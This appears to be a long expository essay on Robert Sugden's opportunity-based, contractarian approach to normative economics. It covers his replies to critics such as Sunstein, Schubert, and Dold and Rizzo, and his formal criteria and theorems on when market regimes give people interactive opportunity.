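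In his 1962 presidential address to the Southern Economic Association, Buchanan argued that economists should study exchange, not the best allocation of resources by some unspecified chooser. Sugden returns to that address and to Buchanan's later work in *What should economists do now?*. Buchanan regarded citizens as sovereigns and the government as their agent, much as a lawyer is the agent of a client. A client who lets the lawyer decide what she "truly" wants has given up some of her authority. Buchanan worried that economists would invite this if they treated preferences as separate from choices, because a third party could then claim to know a person's preferences better than she does. Sugden thinks behavioural economists who purify preferences have done what Buchanan feared.

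Addressing citizens instead of a planner also changes how economists can read the Pareto standard. When they use it to call an arrangement better for society, they can mean that a planner judges it better or that every member of society agrees it is better. Buchanan objected to relying on preferences even under the second reading, because the economist still has to work out what people prefer before those people choose.

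Sugden disagrees with Buchanan about how to defend liberty. In a 1979 paper, Buchanan wrote that people want liberty so that they can become the people they want to become. Sugden recalls going to university at eighteen, excited about new experiences and intellectual challenges, and expecting a degree to lead to a comfortable income. He wasn't trying to improve his preferences. Buchanan's argument gives someone like that no reason to value liberty, and an adviser to actual citizens can rely only on reasons those citizens accept. Sugden is happy for economists to describe their own ideal society, as long as they don't present it as a contractarian argument.

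### Advice about a pension

An economic adviser who does not try to identify people's true preferences still needs some idea of what is in their interest. Sugden compares her to a financial adviser whose client is 30 and choosing a pension plan. At 70 or 80 the client may want to go on a world cruise, pay for care if he develops dementia, help his children buy a home, or leave money to re-home stray dogs. Neither of them knows which of these he will want. The financial adviser can still say that, other things being equal, a larger pension is in his interest. It is not her job to judge which of these uses is best, and her advice does not depend on it.

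The client may later think hard about how to spend the money, and other people may criticise what he does with it, but Sugden argues that nobody has to settle this when the client chooses the plan. In the same way, he thinks, economists can advise citizens to consider what opportunities markets give them, and to let public officials use opportunity as a standard when acting on their behalf. He accepts that "interest" here only means that opportunity is valuable to the person who has it, and does not independently explain why it is valuable.

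The analogy relies heavily on "other things being equal". A larger pension usually means less to spend now, and the analogy does not help the client decide how much to give up. It also assumes he wants to keep his options open, and someone whose preferences keep changing may need a further argument for doing so.

### Rawls and Mill

Philosophers have also justified institutions by what people would agree to under idealized conditions, rather than by what actual people would agree to. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what principles people would choose in the Original Position, an imaginary situation in which nobody knows their own social position, talents or idea of a good life. Sunstein (2021), in *Voluntary agreements*, is more sympathetic to this kind of contract than to Sugden's. In a passage Sugden quotes, he favours it because it leaves out morally irrelevant factors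 that may distort people's actual judgements.

The lamp illustrates the difference. Suppose the neighbours had to vote on equal shares before learning how much the lamp was worth to each of them, with an equal chance of being any of the three. Each would expect an average gain of about $3.33 and might well accept. But the third neighbour, who knows that she will lose $10, has good reason to refuse. Rawls was concerned with basic principles of justice, and his parties are more cautious than people who go by averages, but his theory also relies on what people would agree to without knowledge they in fact have. Sugden likens a real person's relation to her representative in the Original Position to an ordinary shopper's relation to her supposed inner rational agent.

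Ignoring what people know about themselves has an advantage when a rich man refuses to help pay for other people's schooling, because his refusal may rely on the knowledge that Rawls wanted to exclude. Sugden, by contrast, has to find terms that serve the rich man's interests too. He keeps Rawls's view of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and his requirement that people living under a set of principles continue to support them. Sugden thinks a market economy can keep that support only if everyone can expect to share in its benefits, which usually requires some form of social insurance. That gives the rich man a reason to contribute, though perhaps less than Rawls would ask of him.

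The phrase "community of advantage" comes from John Stuart Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Mill was criticising mercantilism, an older doctrine that treated trading countries like shopkeepers trying to undersell each other. He thought countries had learned through commerce to see their neighbours' prosperity as a source of their own. Sugden takes Mill as a spokesman for a liberal tradition in which people cooperate for mutual benefit, markets are networks of such cooperation, and each person judges for herself what benefits her.

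Sugden rejects Mill's utilitarianism, which judges actions and institutions by the total happiness they produce. A utilitarian could accept the third neighbour's loss if the first neighbour's gain added more happiness than the loss removed. *Reconciling the liberal tradition in normative economics* (Qizilbash, 2021) examines how far Sugden's book follows Mill. Sugden agrees with Qizilbash's conclusion that the book's defence of the market has deep roots in Mill, even though its philosophy is not wholly Mill's.

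### Voting against the shops people use

If economic advice is for citizens, it matters that many of them do not want what Sugden recommends. Brennan and Kliemt (2021), in *Sugden's community of advantage*, question whether he can favour both extensive markets and arrangements that rest on everyone's consent. Policies that rely heavily on markets have limited support in practical politics. Brennan and Kliemt attribute this partly to a difference between electoral preferences, which people express when they vote, and market preferences, which they act on when they buy.

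Brennan and Lomasky (2008), in *The Logic of Electoral Preference*, suggest that voters care mostly about expressing an attitude, whereas buyers care mostly about the consequences. One vote is very unlikely to decide a large election, so voters can support a cause with almost no consequence for themselves, but a shopper who supports the same cause has to pay for it. An essay on Econlib describes someone who puts up signs about supporting local business and then drives to Target, a large American chain.

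Sugden finds this explanation convincing. He thinks the residents of a small town could easily have an electoral preference for keeping its traditional shops and a market preference for a new hypermarket. He replies that he is advising them as market participants and does not claim that their market preferences have more authority than their electoral ones. He also does not want anyone to impose free-market policies without democratic approval.

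This reply makes his position consistent, but it limits what he can tell the town. He can say that a hypermarket would widen the range of things residents can buy, but not that they were wrong to vote against it, even if its car park is full. Their vote might even point to a mutual advantage. Suppose every household would rather have a lively town centre than a hypermarket, but no household's own shopping affects whether the centre survives. They may all shop at the hypermarket, and the centre may close as a result. An agreement to limit the hypermarket, or to share the cost of supporting the centre, could then benefit all of them, as the lamp does. If the vote was only a gesture, no such agreement is available. The votes and till receipts are not enough to tell these cases apart.

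### Is there a hidden moral premise?

Brennan and Kliemt also argue that Sugden needs substantive moral assumptions. They say he must either adopt a view from nowhere himself or implicitly rely on non-negotiable norms of respect between people. Godden, in *“The Community of Advantage” by Robert Sugden*, similarly argues that although Sugden tries to avoid absolute moral values, his claim that each person is the ultimate authority on her own interests looks like one.

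Sugden replies that his critics judge him as if he were a moral observer. His role, like the pension adviser's, is to tell people what serves their interests. He does not claim that their choices deserve to be honoured, or that voluntary exchange is the ultimate source of value.

But the pension adviser has one client. Someone advising only the first neighbour might tell her to make the other two pay for the lamp. Sugden rules out such advice from the start, because he advises all the citizens together and looks for terms that benefit each of them. If the first neighbour is strong enough to force the others to pay, she may ask why she should seek an agreement at all. Sugden's approach does seem to assume some norm of mutual respect here, as Brennan and Kliemt suspect. Buchanan openly called the sovereignty of individuals a "normative premise".

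That premise is only part of Sugden's case for classical liberalism, the political tradition that favours individual liberty and extensive markets. He also has to show that suitably regulated markets tend to serve each citizen's interests, and people who accept the premise can dispute that. He is open about his aim, and calls Brennan and Kliemt's description of his book as a restatement of the case for classical liberalism "broadly right".

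### Does welfare matter more than agreement?

Sunstein argues that agreement is not enough when people lack information or suffer from behavioural biases. He says the same of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. In such cases, he sees reason to help people, possibly with mandates and bans as well as nudges. Sugden reports that Sunstein thinks welfare matters most, meaning the kinds of lives people are able to have.

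Sugden answers that "what matters most" is again a moral observer's question. He puts opportunity before welfare because people use it to pursue whatever matters to them, which may well include their health or happiness. He doesn't think an account of the market has to supply advice about health, though he does not deny that health is part of well-being or that people can benefit from such advice. He also accepts that economists can recommend some protective policies to citizens, provided the citizens acknowledge the errors those policies would correct.

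Sunstein and Sugden still disagree about people who do not acknowledge an error. Suppose a man takes out a ruinous loan and insists that he knows what he is doing. Sunstein can advise a legislator to ban such loans because the man will be worse off with one. Sugden can try to persuade the man, but if that fails, he has no further argument for a ban based on the man's own good.

Sunstein also argues that contractarianism in political philosophy and enthusiasm for private contracts rest on different grounds. That seems right, and contractarians can use the distinction. Even if a lender and a borrower both sign a loan contract, it does not follow that every citizen has reason to accept a law enforcing such contracts. Citizens who think they might be tempted to sign one could agree in advance to cap interest rates, and an adviser could recommend the cap to them without claiming to know their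 welfare better than they do.

### People who cannot bargain

Advice can be addressed to citizens only if they are able to consider it. A two-year-old or a person with severe dementia cannot weigh up terms and accept or refuse them. This poses no special difficulty for a planner, who counts these people's welfare in the total like anyone else's.

A contractarian can include some of them by considering their whole lives. Most children grow up, and an adult can judge whether the schooling and vaccinations she received as a child served her interests. Sugden's pension client can save for his own care in case he develops dementia. He also has reason to support public care that he may need, and he can agree to it while he can still understand it.

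This does not help someone who has had a severe cognitive disability since birth and will never be able to take part in an agreement. Other citizens may care about her and agree to pay for her support, but then her interests count only because they care. If they stopped caring, an argument from mutual advantage would give them no reason to keep supporting her.

Earlier consent has limits too. A woman with dementia may want to go out alone, although she once agreed to arrangements that would keep her indoors. Her carer can leave her many choices, such as what to wear and when to eat, but has to decide whether going out is too dangerous. In making that decision, the carer judges what is good for someone else, much as a planner would.

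Sugden accepts that contractarian theory has a limited scope. For instance, he excludes a person's resolution to run every morning because it involves nobody else. Leaving out people who cannot bargain would be a more serious limitation, because economic arrangements affect them too. A contractarian who wants to protect them for their own sake needs a further principle, such as a duty of care, that does not depend on what they can offer in return.

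## Why would someone with unstable preferences want more options?

A 30-year-old has reason to want a larger pension even though he does not know how he will spend it. Sugden extends this reasoning to people who expect to keep changing their minds. Under his Individual Opportunity Criterion, having more opportunity is in each person's interest, whether or not her choices reveal consistent preferences. Her opportunity set contains every option she is free to choose. In a market, it consists of every combination of goods she could get by trading at current prices, so it depends on what other people are willing to buy and sell.

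If a café adds soup to a menu of sandwiches without changing its prices, every customer's opportunity set grows. This is in the interest of all of them according to the criterion, including those who never order soup. If the café replaces the sandwiches with soup, neither menu contains the other, and the criterion alone doesn't determine which is better.

### A cold drink on a hot day

Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, imagines going into a shop on a hot day to buy a newspaper and passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He is thirsty but normally dislikes sweet drinks, and he can't tell which feeling is stronger. He buys one. Unknown to him, he would have walked past if the cans had been on a lower shelf.

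Suppose a man wants to buy a can of drink, but his preference for it is unstable. On reflection, he might not stand by his wish for that can, but he does stand by his wish to be free to buy what he feels like buying. The argument for judging welfare by opportunity depends on this difference. Similarly, a woman may order pasta at 10:00 for that evening's meal and want chicken at 10:30, and may have no explanation for the change. At both times, she can still want to be free to have whichever she fancies.

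Sugden finds it believable that many people value getting what they want, when they want it, and have never felt that this needed further justification. A critic could object that satisfying a preference matters only if there is some reason behind it, and a can's position on a shelf is a weak reason for choosing it. Sugden replies that an adviser to citizens needs only a believable and consistent account of what citizens value, and does not have to justify it.

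The 2005 paper claims only that people who find this idea attractive can hold it coherently. The criterion in his book is more ambitious because it covers each person's interest, and many of his critics doubt that he can justify extending the idea from some people to everyone.

### Joe and the lottery ticket

Even the modest claim needs defending, because people who change their minds can lose money. Sugden examines this with an invented character, also called Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. If Joe buys it, he can later sell it back for £9. On each occasion, he is equally likely to be happy or unhappy. There is evidence that people take fewer risks when happy, so Sugden assumes that Joe values the ticket at more than £11 when unhappy and at less than £9 when happy.

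Joe starts out unhappy and buys the ticket. He then has an even chance of being happy on the second occasion and selling it, which would leave him £2 poorer with no ticket. In that case, he would have been better off, in either mood, if he had never bought it.

Decision theorists usually analyse such a case by treating the two moods as two people. Sugden gives each of them a utility of 0 if Joe never buys and −1 if he buys and sells. If Joe keeps the ticket, unhappy Joe gets 2 and happy Joe gets −2. Each then has these expected utilities under three sets of rules:

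| | Unhappy Joe | Happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Joe may buy and may sell back | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Joe may buy but may not sell back | 2 | −2 |
| Joe may not buy | 0 | 0 |

Unhappy Joe would ban selling and happy Joe would ban buying, so neither would leave Joe free to do both. Averaging their utilities does not favor full freedom either. With equal weights, full freedom scores −0.5 and each restriction scores 0, and no other weights rank full freedom first.

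Sugden thinks this analysis leaves out the continuing Joe, who lives through both moods. He proposes that this Joe is simply whoever Joe is at each moment. He bought when he wanted to buy and later sold when he wanted to sell. Joe can admit that he lost £2 and still regard both decisions as his own.

The formal version compares sets of options without using the utilities. One option dominates another if it is better on every ranking Joe might have. A set is at least as good as a second set if, for each option in the second, it contains one that is at least as good on all of those rankings. Call having no ticket and no loss *x*, having no ticket and a £2 loss *y*, and keeping the ticket *z*. The argument has three steps:

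1. Joe would rather have *x* than *y* in either mood. A choice between *x* and *y* is therefore worth no more to him than *x* alone.
2. Once he has bought the ticket, *x* is no longer available. Happy Joe prefers *y* and unhappy Joe prefers *z*, so a choice between *y* and *z* is worth more than *z* alone.
3. At the start, Joe can keep *x* or buy the ticket and face the choice between *y* and *z* later. He might want to do either, so taking away the chance to buy, or the later chance to sell, would take away something of value.

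Full freedom therefore comes first, the ban on selling second and the ban on buying last. The comparison doesn't depend on probabilities, so the order would be the same even if Joe were almost certain to sell at a loss, as long as he might want to do either thing each time. So the result shows that someone can consistently value the freedom to reverse a decision, but it gives a person who would rather have the £2 no reason to value that freedom.

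### Who speaks for a person who changes her mind?

Sugden (2004) based the opportunity criterion on the idea that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. A responsible person, in his sense, treats her past, present and future choices as her own, even if they are inconsistent or she does not approve of all of them. In *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010), Sugden contrasts such people with the "rational" agents of standard theory.

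In an invented example, Clare has £20 to spare. On Monday she plans to save it for a concert on Saturday. On Friday she joins her friends for dinner and spends it. On Saturday evening she regrets spending it.

A planner has to decide whether the concert or the dinner was better for Clare. She favoured the concert on two days out of three, but counting days is a poor way to decide, because the dinner would have won if the planner had asked her every hour on Friday evening. He could trust Monday's plan because she made it calmly. But she made it before she was hungry and before her friends invited her, and hunger and an invitation may be good reasons to go to dinner. He could also ask which of her desires she identifies with, or give Monday's Clare and Friday's Clare different weights. Whichever method he uses, if he decides that the concert was better, he can improve her welfare by making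 sure she can't spend the money on Friday.

If Clare is a responsible person, her preferences on one day don't take priority over her preferences on another. She made the plan, she broke it, and she now wishes she hadn't. An adviser doesn't have to choose between the concert and the dinner to tell her that being able to afford either is in her interest.

Clare's regret on Saturday is not necessarily a reason to shrink her opportunity set. She regrets going to dinner, but she may not regret having been free to go. It also matters whether she would have regretted the other choice. If she would have spent the concert wishing she were with her friends, we could infer from her regret only that she tends to miss whatever she gives up.

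Suppose instead that Clare breaks similar plans on ten Fridays, regrets two of the dinners and is glad of the other eight. Locking up her money would prevent the two bad evenings, but also the eight good ones. If she regretted nine of the dinners and never regretted staying in, the case for a lock would be much stronger, especially if she asked for one herself. Sugden accepts that people sometimes have good reason to restrict themselves. Someone who enjoys alcohol might support laws that stop people from making decisions with serious long-term consequences while drunk. But he thinks such cases are exceptions, and that people usually expect some instability in their preferences without wishing to disown it.

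### Learning what to like

In *Opportunity and preference learning*, the economist Christian Schubert (2015) doubts that people would want to be like this responsible person. He objects that Sugden assumes people who are unsure of their future preferences will reject every kind of self-constraint, which he thinks lacks psychological substance. This is a serious objection for a contractarian, who can recommend opportunity to citizens only if they recognise themselves in the person the argument describes.

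As his title suggests, Schubert thinks preference learning is missing. People learn new preferences, and what they learn depends partly on what they have the opportunity to try. Dold and Schubert (2018) argue that the capacity to learn new preferences and reflect on them is what unifies a person over time. Sugden's Joe, by contrast, switches between two attitudes to risk without learning from either.

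If people form their tastes by trying things, they have reason to care about the kind of opportunity they get as well as its extent. Suppose two music libraries have 1,000 albums each. One has only pop, while the other has pop, jazz and opera. Neither library contains the other, so the criterion does not rank them, but a teenager who wants to find out what she likes has reason to prefer the mixed one. Now suppose the mixed library adds 5,000 pop albums. By the criterion, her opportunities have grown, but she may be less likely to come across an opera and find out that she loves it.

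Sugden's reply to Schubert defends his project as a whole. He suspects that the presumption in favour of markets can survive without coherent preferences. Schubert is puzzled that Sugden keeps the idea of consumer sovereignty, which Schubert associates with satisfying preferences. Sugden is trying to separate consumer sovereignty from preference satisfaction.

Sugden disagrees with Buchanan about self-improvement. In a 2020 interview quoted in *The limits of opportunity-only* (Dold and Rizzo 2021), he says that he has "never felt this desire to change myself" and suspects that most people are the same. That is only a hunch, and Schubert's objection does not depend on people having this desire, since the teenager may just want to listen to something good. But the objection does not show that she would be better off with fewer albums, because a librarian could put the operas near the door and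 leave all 6,000 albums on the shelves.

### The town with a new hypermarket

The economists Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo argue that people care about their opportunities and also about their sense of agency, the feeling that they are competent and that their choices are their own. They take this idea of agency from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000), Deci and Ryan hold that people have innate psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection to others).

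More options could weaken the feeling of being in control. For example, shops can make a product look more attractive by placing a similar but clearly worse one beside it. In Sugden's formal comparison, the worse product neither adds to a shopper's opportunities nor reduces them. Dold and Rizzo think it may weaken her sense of control, because she is now more likely to choose according to how the shelf is arranged. Someone who cares about agency could therefore prefer a small set of options, from which she feels she is really choosing, to a much larger set that contains it. That would violate the criterion. Dold and Rizzo do not rely on the claim that large selections overwhelm people, and they agree with Sugden that retailers tend to find ways of keeping shopping simple.

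In their contribution to the 2021 symposium, Dold and Rizzo illustrate this concern with the example of a small town with a new hypermarket. Residents may like its range and prices but fear what regular shopping there will do to their tastes and habits, and may feel less in control of their own lives as a result.

Sugden agrees that a sense of competence and autonomy contributes to most people's well-being, and that it tends to grow in settings that offer manageable challenges and chances to develop new tastes. But he treats it like health, as something people can look after by choosing among their options. For example, someone with two job offers can take the more interesting one even if it pays less, and a resident who values her relationship with the local grocer can keep shopping at his store.

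This works for the resident as long as the grocer stays in business. If the hypermarket drives him out, she has gained one shop and lost another, so her new opportunity set does not contain the old one. The criterion then does not determine whether the change was in her interest.

Sugden admits that two versions of the case cause more trouble for his argument. In one, residents wish they could stay away from the hypermarket but cannot resist its range and prices. He wrote little in his book about people who acknowledge such a problem in themselves, and he concedes that his scepticism there about how common they are was "perhaps too casual".

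In the other, the hypermarket changes its customers' tastes, and their neighbours pick up the new tastes from them. A resident who has never been inside may come to feel less in control of her own life, although she has lost no options and made no choice that led to this. Sugden concedes that his book did not consider this possibility. It differs from the closure of the grocer's shop, which affects her by changing what she can buy.

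How much this second concession matters depends on how residents respond. People have always picked up tastes from their neighbours, and the habit of shopping at the grocer's presumably spread the same way. If a resident comes to like hypermarket food and feels that the taste is her own, she has lost no sense of agency. Dold and Rizzo need cases in which she feels that her tastes have changed against her will. Their example makes such cases easy to imagine but does not show how common they are.

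### Opportunities and the skills to use them

Since 2021, critics have mostly developed the argument about agency. Dold and Lewis (2023), in *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*, borrow the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between the options people have and the process by which they choose. Suppose two tenants can choose from the same ten flats, but one has a week to decide and the other has an agent pressing her to sign within five minutes. The second tenant has good reason to complain, even though their opportunity sets are the same.

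Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. Sugden describes agency as a person's sense of being in control of her actions, and they argue that people need "agentic capabilities" to have that sense. Dold and Rizzo earlier described these as the abilities to imagine different futures and weigh up ways of reaching them. A school leaver who can apply for fifty apprenticeships, but has no idea what any of them would be like, may feel less in control than one who understands five.

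Sugden (2023), in *Self-realisation and usefulness*, had already criticised the psychological theory behind this argument. In an experiment that Deci published in 1971, students worked on puzzles in three sessions, and some were paid in the second. In the third, when nobody was paid, those students spent less time on the puzzles than the others. Deci and Ryan later treated activities that people do for interest, fun or challenge as the model of self-determined action. Sugden complains that this makes play the ideal form of human life. A plumber who mends boilers for a living would fall short, even if she took satisfaction in being useful to her customers and earning their money.

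This is a reasonable complaint about the theory's ideal, but the school leaver could still need help to understand her options, whether she wants a job that feels like play or one that pays well. The theory's own evidence, though, does not suggest that options are generally bad for agency. As Sugden reports, Deci and Ryan cite findings that threats, surveillance and deadlines reduce people's interest in an activity for its own sake, while opportunities for choice increase it. Better skills and more options may both help. If so, the 2025 paper gives citizens a reason to want other things as well as opportunity, but no general reason to want less opportunity.

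### What does it take to be in control?

A dispute about autonomy underlies these arguments. On one view, a person acts autonomously only if she endorses the desire she acts on. If Clare wanted dinner on Friday but wished she were not the sort of person who gives in to such desires, she would be less autonomous at the restaurant than a friend who is happy to be spontaneous. Some writers on behavioural policy hold the related view that psychological influences on choice reduce autonomy. Sugden mentions Julian Le Grand and Bill New, who say that such influences cause failures of reasoning that amount to "a limited loss of autonomy".

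Sugden rejects both ideas. He thinks a person is autonomous if she feels in control of her actions, whether or not she also judges that she approves of them. In his view, Clare is autonomous if she feels that she is deciding to go to dinner, even if the smell of food had a lot to do with it. He sees no reason why a choice should be less his own because ordinary psychological mechanisms produced it, since he thinks nothing else could govern his choices.

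Although they disagree with Sugden on other points, Dold and Rizzo also define agency by how it feels to the chooser. They acknowledge that this is a limitation in cases like the "happy slave", who has adapted so thoroughly to oppression that he feels his choices are his own. They accept the limitation because they regard welfare as subjective. Requiring people to endorse their desires would not clearly solve the problem, since someone who has adapted that thoroughly may also endorse his.

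The feeling of control is also hard to apply to the exceptions that Sugden allows. Clare may feel fully in control on Friday and still decide, after many such Fridays, that she disowns the desire for dinner. In a note to the 2005 paper, Sugden suggests treating a disowned desire as if it belonged to someone else, so that the continuing person is in effect dealing with another player. But the desire felt like hers when she acted on it, so only her later judgement can make it alien. For these cases, at least, Sugden seems to need the kind of endorsement that he leaves out of his account of autonomy.

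## How can an economy be tested without assuming preferences?

The Individual Opportunity Criterion is not enough to judge a whole economy, because each person's options depend on what others choose. If ten customers can each afford the last loaf of bread, the loaf is in ten opportunity sets, but only one customer can take it home. Adding up the sizes of the sets would count the loaf ten times.

Sugden therefore distinguishes individual opportunity from interactive opportunity, which is what a group can achieve just by trading among themselves. An economy passes his test if every group has the chance to make any exchange that its members could carry out and might all want. In *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, McQuillin and Sugden (2012) proposed a version of this test for economies in which people can also store goods and change their minds. In *Characterising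 competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, Sugden (2016) strengthened it and proved that competitive markets pass.

### The model

The model describes an exchange economy, in which people trade goods they already have and nobody produces anything. All trading happens in one period. In an invented economy of two people, Ella has £10 and no apples, and Ravi has 10 apples and no money. These holdings are their endowments.

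An acquisition is the list of changes in a person's holdings, with a minus sign for anything she gives up. If Ella buys four apples from Ravi for £4, her acquisition is (−4, +4), with money written first, and his is (+4, −4). Nobody can give up more of a good than she has, so if *e* is her endowment of the good and *q* is her acquisition of it, *q* must be at least −*e*.

Acquisitions are feasible together if they add up to zero for every good, so that whatever one person gains, someone else gives up. This means that people cannot throw things away. Sugden wanted the model to cover things that people would rather not have, such as an old sofa with a negative price, which the owner must pay someone to take.

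In this model, a regime gives every person an opportunity set, whose options are acquisitions. Suppose a trading institution offers to buy and sell apples at £1 each. Ella can then choose (−*x*, +*x*) for any *x* from 0 to 10, and Ravi can choose (+*x*, −*x*). Sugden leaves open who makes these offers. It could be an auctioneer, a government planner or, as in his 2004 paper, a set of traders competing for profit.

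A combination of acquisitions is allowable if each person's part of it is in her opportunity set. An allowable combination may still be infeasible. For example, Ella is free to buy ten apples and Ravi is free to sell none, but these two things cannot happen together.

An acquisition is dominated for a person if her opportunity set contains another that leaves her with more money and the same amount of everything else. Paying £6 for four apples is dominated for Ella, because she can buy four for £4. Money is the only good that Sugden assumes everyone wants more of, so this is the only kind of comparison he makes on people's behalf.

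The last part of the model is a choice function for each person, which specifies what she would choose from any opportunity set. Her choices do not have to fit a ranking. Ella might buy four apples when she is free to buy up to ten, but only one when she is free to buy up to five. Both options are available each time, so her choices are inconsistent under standard theory. Sugden assumes only that her choice is predictable once the context is known. The market clears if the acquisitions that people choose are feasible together. It clears in the example because Ella chooses to buy four apples at £1 each and Ravi chooses to sell four.

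### Two interactive criteria

A regime satisfies the Interactive Opportunity Criterion if two conditions hold:

1. The market clears.
2. Every feasible combination of acquisitions for the whole population is either allowable or dominated for at least one person.

If a regime fails the second condition, there is an exchange people are not free to make, even though the economy has the resources for it and nobody has an obvious reason to refuse it. Without the first condition, a regime could pass by promising all the money and all the apples to Ella and also to Ravi.

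The Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion applies the second condition to every group, from one person to the whole population, and counts only exchanges that the group can make with its own endowments. In *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, a review of Sugden's book, Mitrouchev says the criterion requires that people collectively be able to make any feasible transaction among themselves that they might find mutually acceptable.

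Because a group of one can only keep what it has, the strong criterion requires that each person be free to keep her endowment, unless the regime offers her the same goods and more money.

### Two people and ten apples

Any feasible exchange between Ella and Ravi moves some number of apples, *x*, from him to her and some number of pounds, *m*, from her to him. At a price of £1 there are three possibilities:

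- If *m* equals *x*, both parts of the exchange are in their opportunity sets, so it is allowable.
- If *m* is more than *x*, Ella is paying too much. She could have the same apples for £*x*, so the exchange is dominated for her.
- If *m* is less than *x*, Ravi is receiving too little. He could sell the same apples for £*x*, so the exchange is dominated for him.

This covers every exchange between them. Each is also free not to trade, so the regime passes the strong criterion as well.

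Now suppose the government bans trade. Ella and Ravi can then only keep what they have. The market clears, because keeping what they have is feasible. But the ban fails the test, because trading four apples for £4 is not allowable and is not dominated for either of them, since neither has another way to end up with the same number of apples.

A quota of two apples at £1 each fails too. The table shows how several exchanges fare under the three regimes. "Missing" means the exchange is feasible but neither allowable nor dominated for anyone.

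| Exchange | Free trade at £1 | Trade banned | Quota of two apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | allowable | allowable | allowable |
| 2 apples for £2 | allowable | missing | allowable |
| 2 apples for £3 | dominated for Ella | missing | dominated for Ella |
| 4 apples for £4 | allowable | missing | missing |
| 4 apples for £3 | dominated for Ravi | missing | missing |

One missing exchange is enough for a regime to fail. Nobody has to show that Ella and Ravi would have made it.

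A small tax shows how the two criteria differ. Suppose the regime takes £2 from Ella, gives it to Ravi, and then lets them trade at £1 an apple. Ella would like to keep her £10, but that outcome is dominated for Ravi, who would have £2 less and the same apples. Every other exchange between them that the regime rules out is also dominated for one of them, so the regime passes the test for the whole population. But the strong criterion also considers Ella on her own, and the regime fails it because she cannot keep her endowment and is offered nothing better in its place.

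### Why market prices pass

Sugden calls a regime "single-price" if every good has one market price and everyone can trade at that price or on better terms. His Strong Market Opportunity Theorem is that every single-price regime in which the market clears satisfies the strong criterion. The proof is short. Take any group and any exchange that is feasible within it, and value each member's part at market prices:

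value = money acquired + (price of good 2 × amount acquired) + (price of good 3 × amount acquired) + …

1. The exchange is feasible, so the group's acquisitions of each good add up to zero. Multiplying zero by a price still gives zero, so the members' values add up to zero.
2. Either every member's part is worth exactly zero, or at least one member's part is worth less than zero.
3. If every part is worth zero, each member could make her part of the exchange by trading at market prices. The exchange is then allowable, unless the regime offers someone better terms, in which case it is dominated for her.
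4. If someone's part is worth less than zero, she is giving up more than she gets. She could make the same changes in her other goods at market prices and have money left over, so the exchange is dominated for her.

To see this with three people, suppose that Nadia joins them with loaves of bread, and that a loaf costs £3 and an apple £1. Ella gives £4 and receives one loaf, so at market prices she gains −4 + 3 = −1. Nadia gives the loaf and receives four apples, gaining −3 + 4 = +1. Ravi gives the apples and receives the £4, gaining −4 + 4 = 0. The gains add up to zero, and Ella, whose gain is negative, could do better elsewhere by buying the loaf for £3.

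Preferences do not appear in the proof. People's actual choices matter only for whether the market clears. In the 2021 symposium, Bernheim suggested that Sugden's criterion would often be as indecisive as Bernheim's own method is when a person chooses inconsistently. Sugden replied that his criterion does not have this problem, because it does not rank options by what people choose.

### Two prices for the same apple

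A regime with more than one price can also pass the test. Sugden gives an example with two people and two prices. In an invented version, Grace and Hugo each start with £10 and 10 apples. Grace may buy apples at £1 or sell them at £3, while Hugo may buy at £3 or sell at £1. Hugo buys two apples from Grace for £6, and the market clears.

The regime satisfies the strong criterion even though its terms favour Grace, because any particular exchange between her and Hugo has only one price. When apples go from Grace to Hugo, both face a price of £3. If he paid more, the exchange would be dominated for him, and if he paid less, it would be dominated for her. When apples go from Hugo to Grace, both face a price of £1, and the same reasoning applies.

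Suppose the economy is duplicated, so that there are two Graces and two Hugos with the same endowments, choice functions and opportunity sets. One Hugo could now sell an apple to the other for £2. Under the regime, a Hugo can buy an apple only for £3 and sell one only for £1, so a price of £2 would give both of them better terms. This exchange is feasible, but it is neither allowable nor dominated for either Hugo, so the regime fails the test with four people even though it passed with two.

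The Opportunity Convergence Theorem generalises this result. Sugden proves that if a regime satisfies the strong criterion however many times the economy is copied, it must clear the market and be as close as one likes to a single-price regime. "Close" means that, for some single list of prices, every acquisition a person could make at those prices is within a tiny distance of one that is allowable or dominated for her.

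The proof uses each person's missing acquisitions, meaning those that are neither allowable nor dominated for her. Suppose some weighted average of these acquisitions, possibly from different people, leaves the quantity of every good unchanged. For example, Hugo can neither buy one apple for £2.50 nor sell two for £5, and both acquisitions are missing for him. With two-thirds of the weight on buying and one-third on selling, the average is zero. In an economy with three Hugos, two could each buy an apple from the third. The money and apples balance, so the exchange is feasible and the criterion fails.

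So if the criterion never fails, no weighted average of missing acquisitions can be zero. A standard result in geometry then implies that a straight line through the point of no change, or a flat surface if there are more than two goods, will avoid all the missing acquisitions. The slope of this line gives the price. The theorem shows only that the regime is close to single-price, because the weights in an average might not be fractions that a finite group can match exactly.

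Exact copies of an economy are artificial, as Sugden acknowledges, but copying lets him change its size while holding everything else constant. The example of the two Hugos suggests that what matters outside the model is whether anyone else is in the same position as the person treated worse. If he has nobody to trade with except the person the regime favours, the regime can treat him worse than others and still pass. Once there are others in his position, the same treatment blocks exchanges between them.

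### Pareto optimality and the core

These results closely resemble two older ones, the Fundamental Theorems of welfare economics, which Sugden describes in *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* as the most abstract account of what markets do well. The first is that in an idealised market economy, every competitive equilibrium (roughly, a state in which each good trades at a single price that clears the market) is Pareto optimal. The second is that every Pareto optimal outcome is a competitive equilibrium for some initial distribution of property.

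The core is a stricter standard than Pareto optimality. An outcome is in the core if no group could use its own endowments to make one of its members better off without making another member worse off. Francis Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 that only competitive equilibria meet this standard in a large enough economy, and Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a version of this in 1963.

| With preferences | With opportunities |
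|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Interactive Opportunity Criterion |
| The core | Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion |
| Every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal | Every market-clearing single-price regime satisfies the Interactive Opportunity Criterion |
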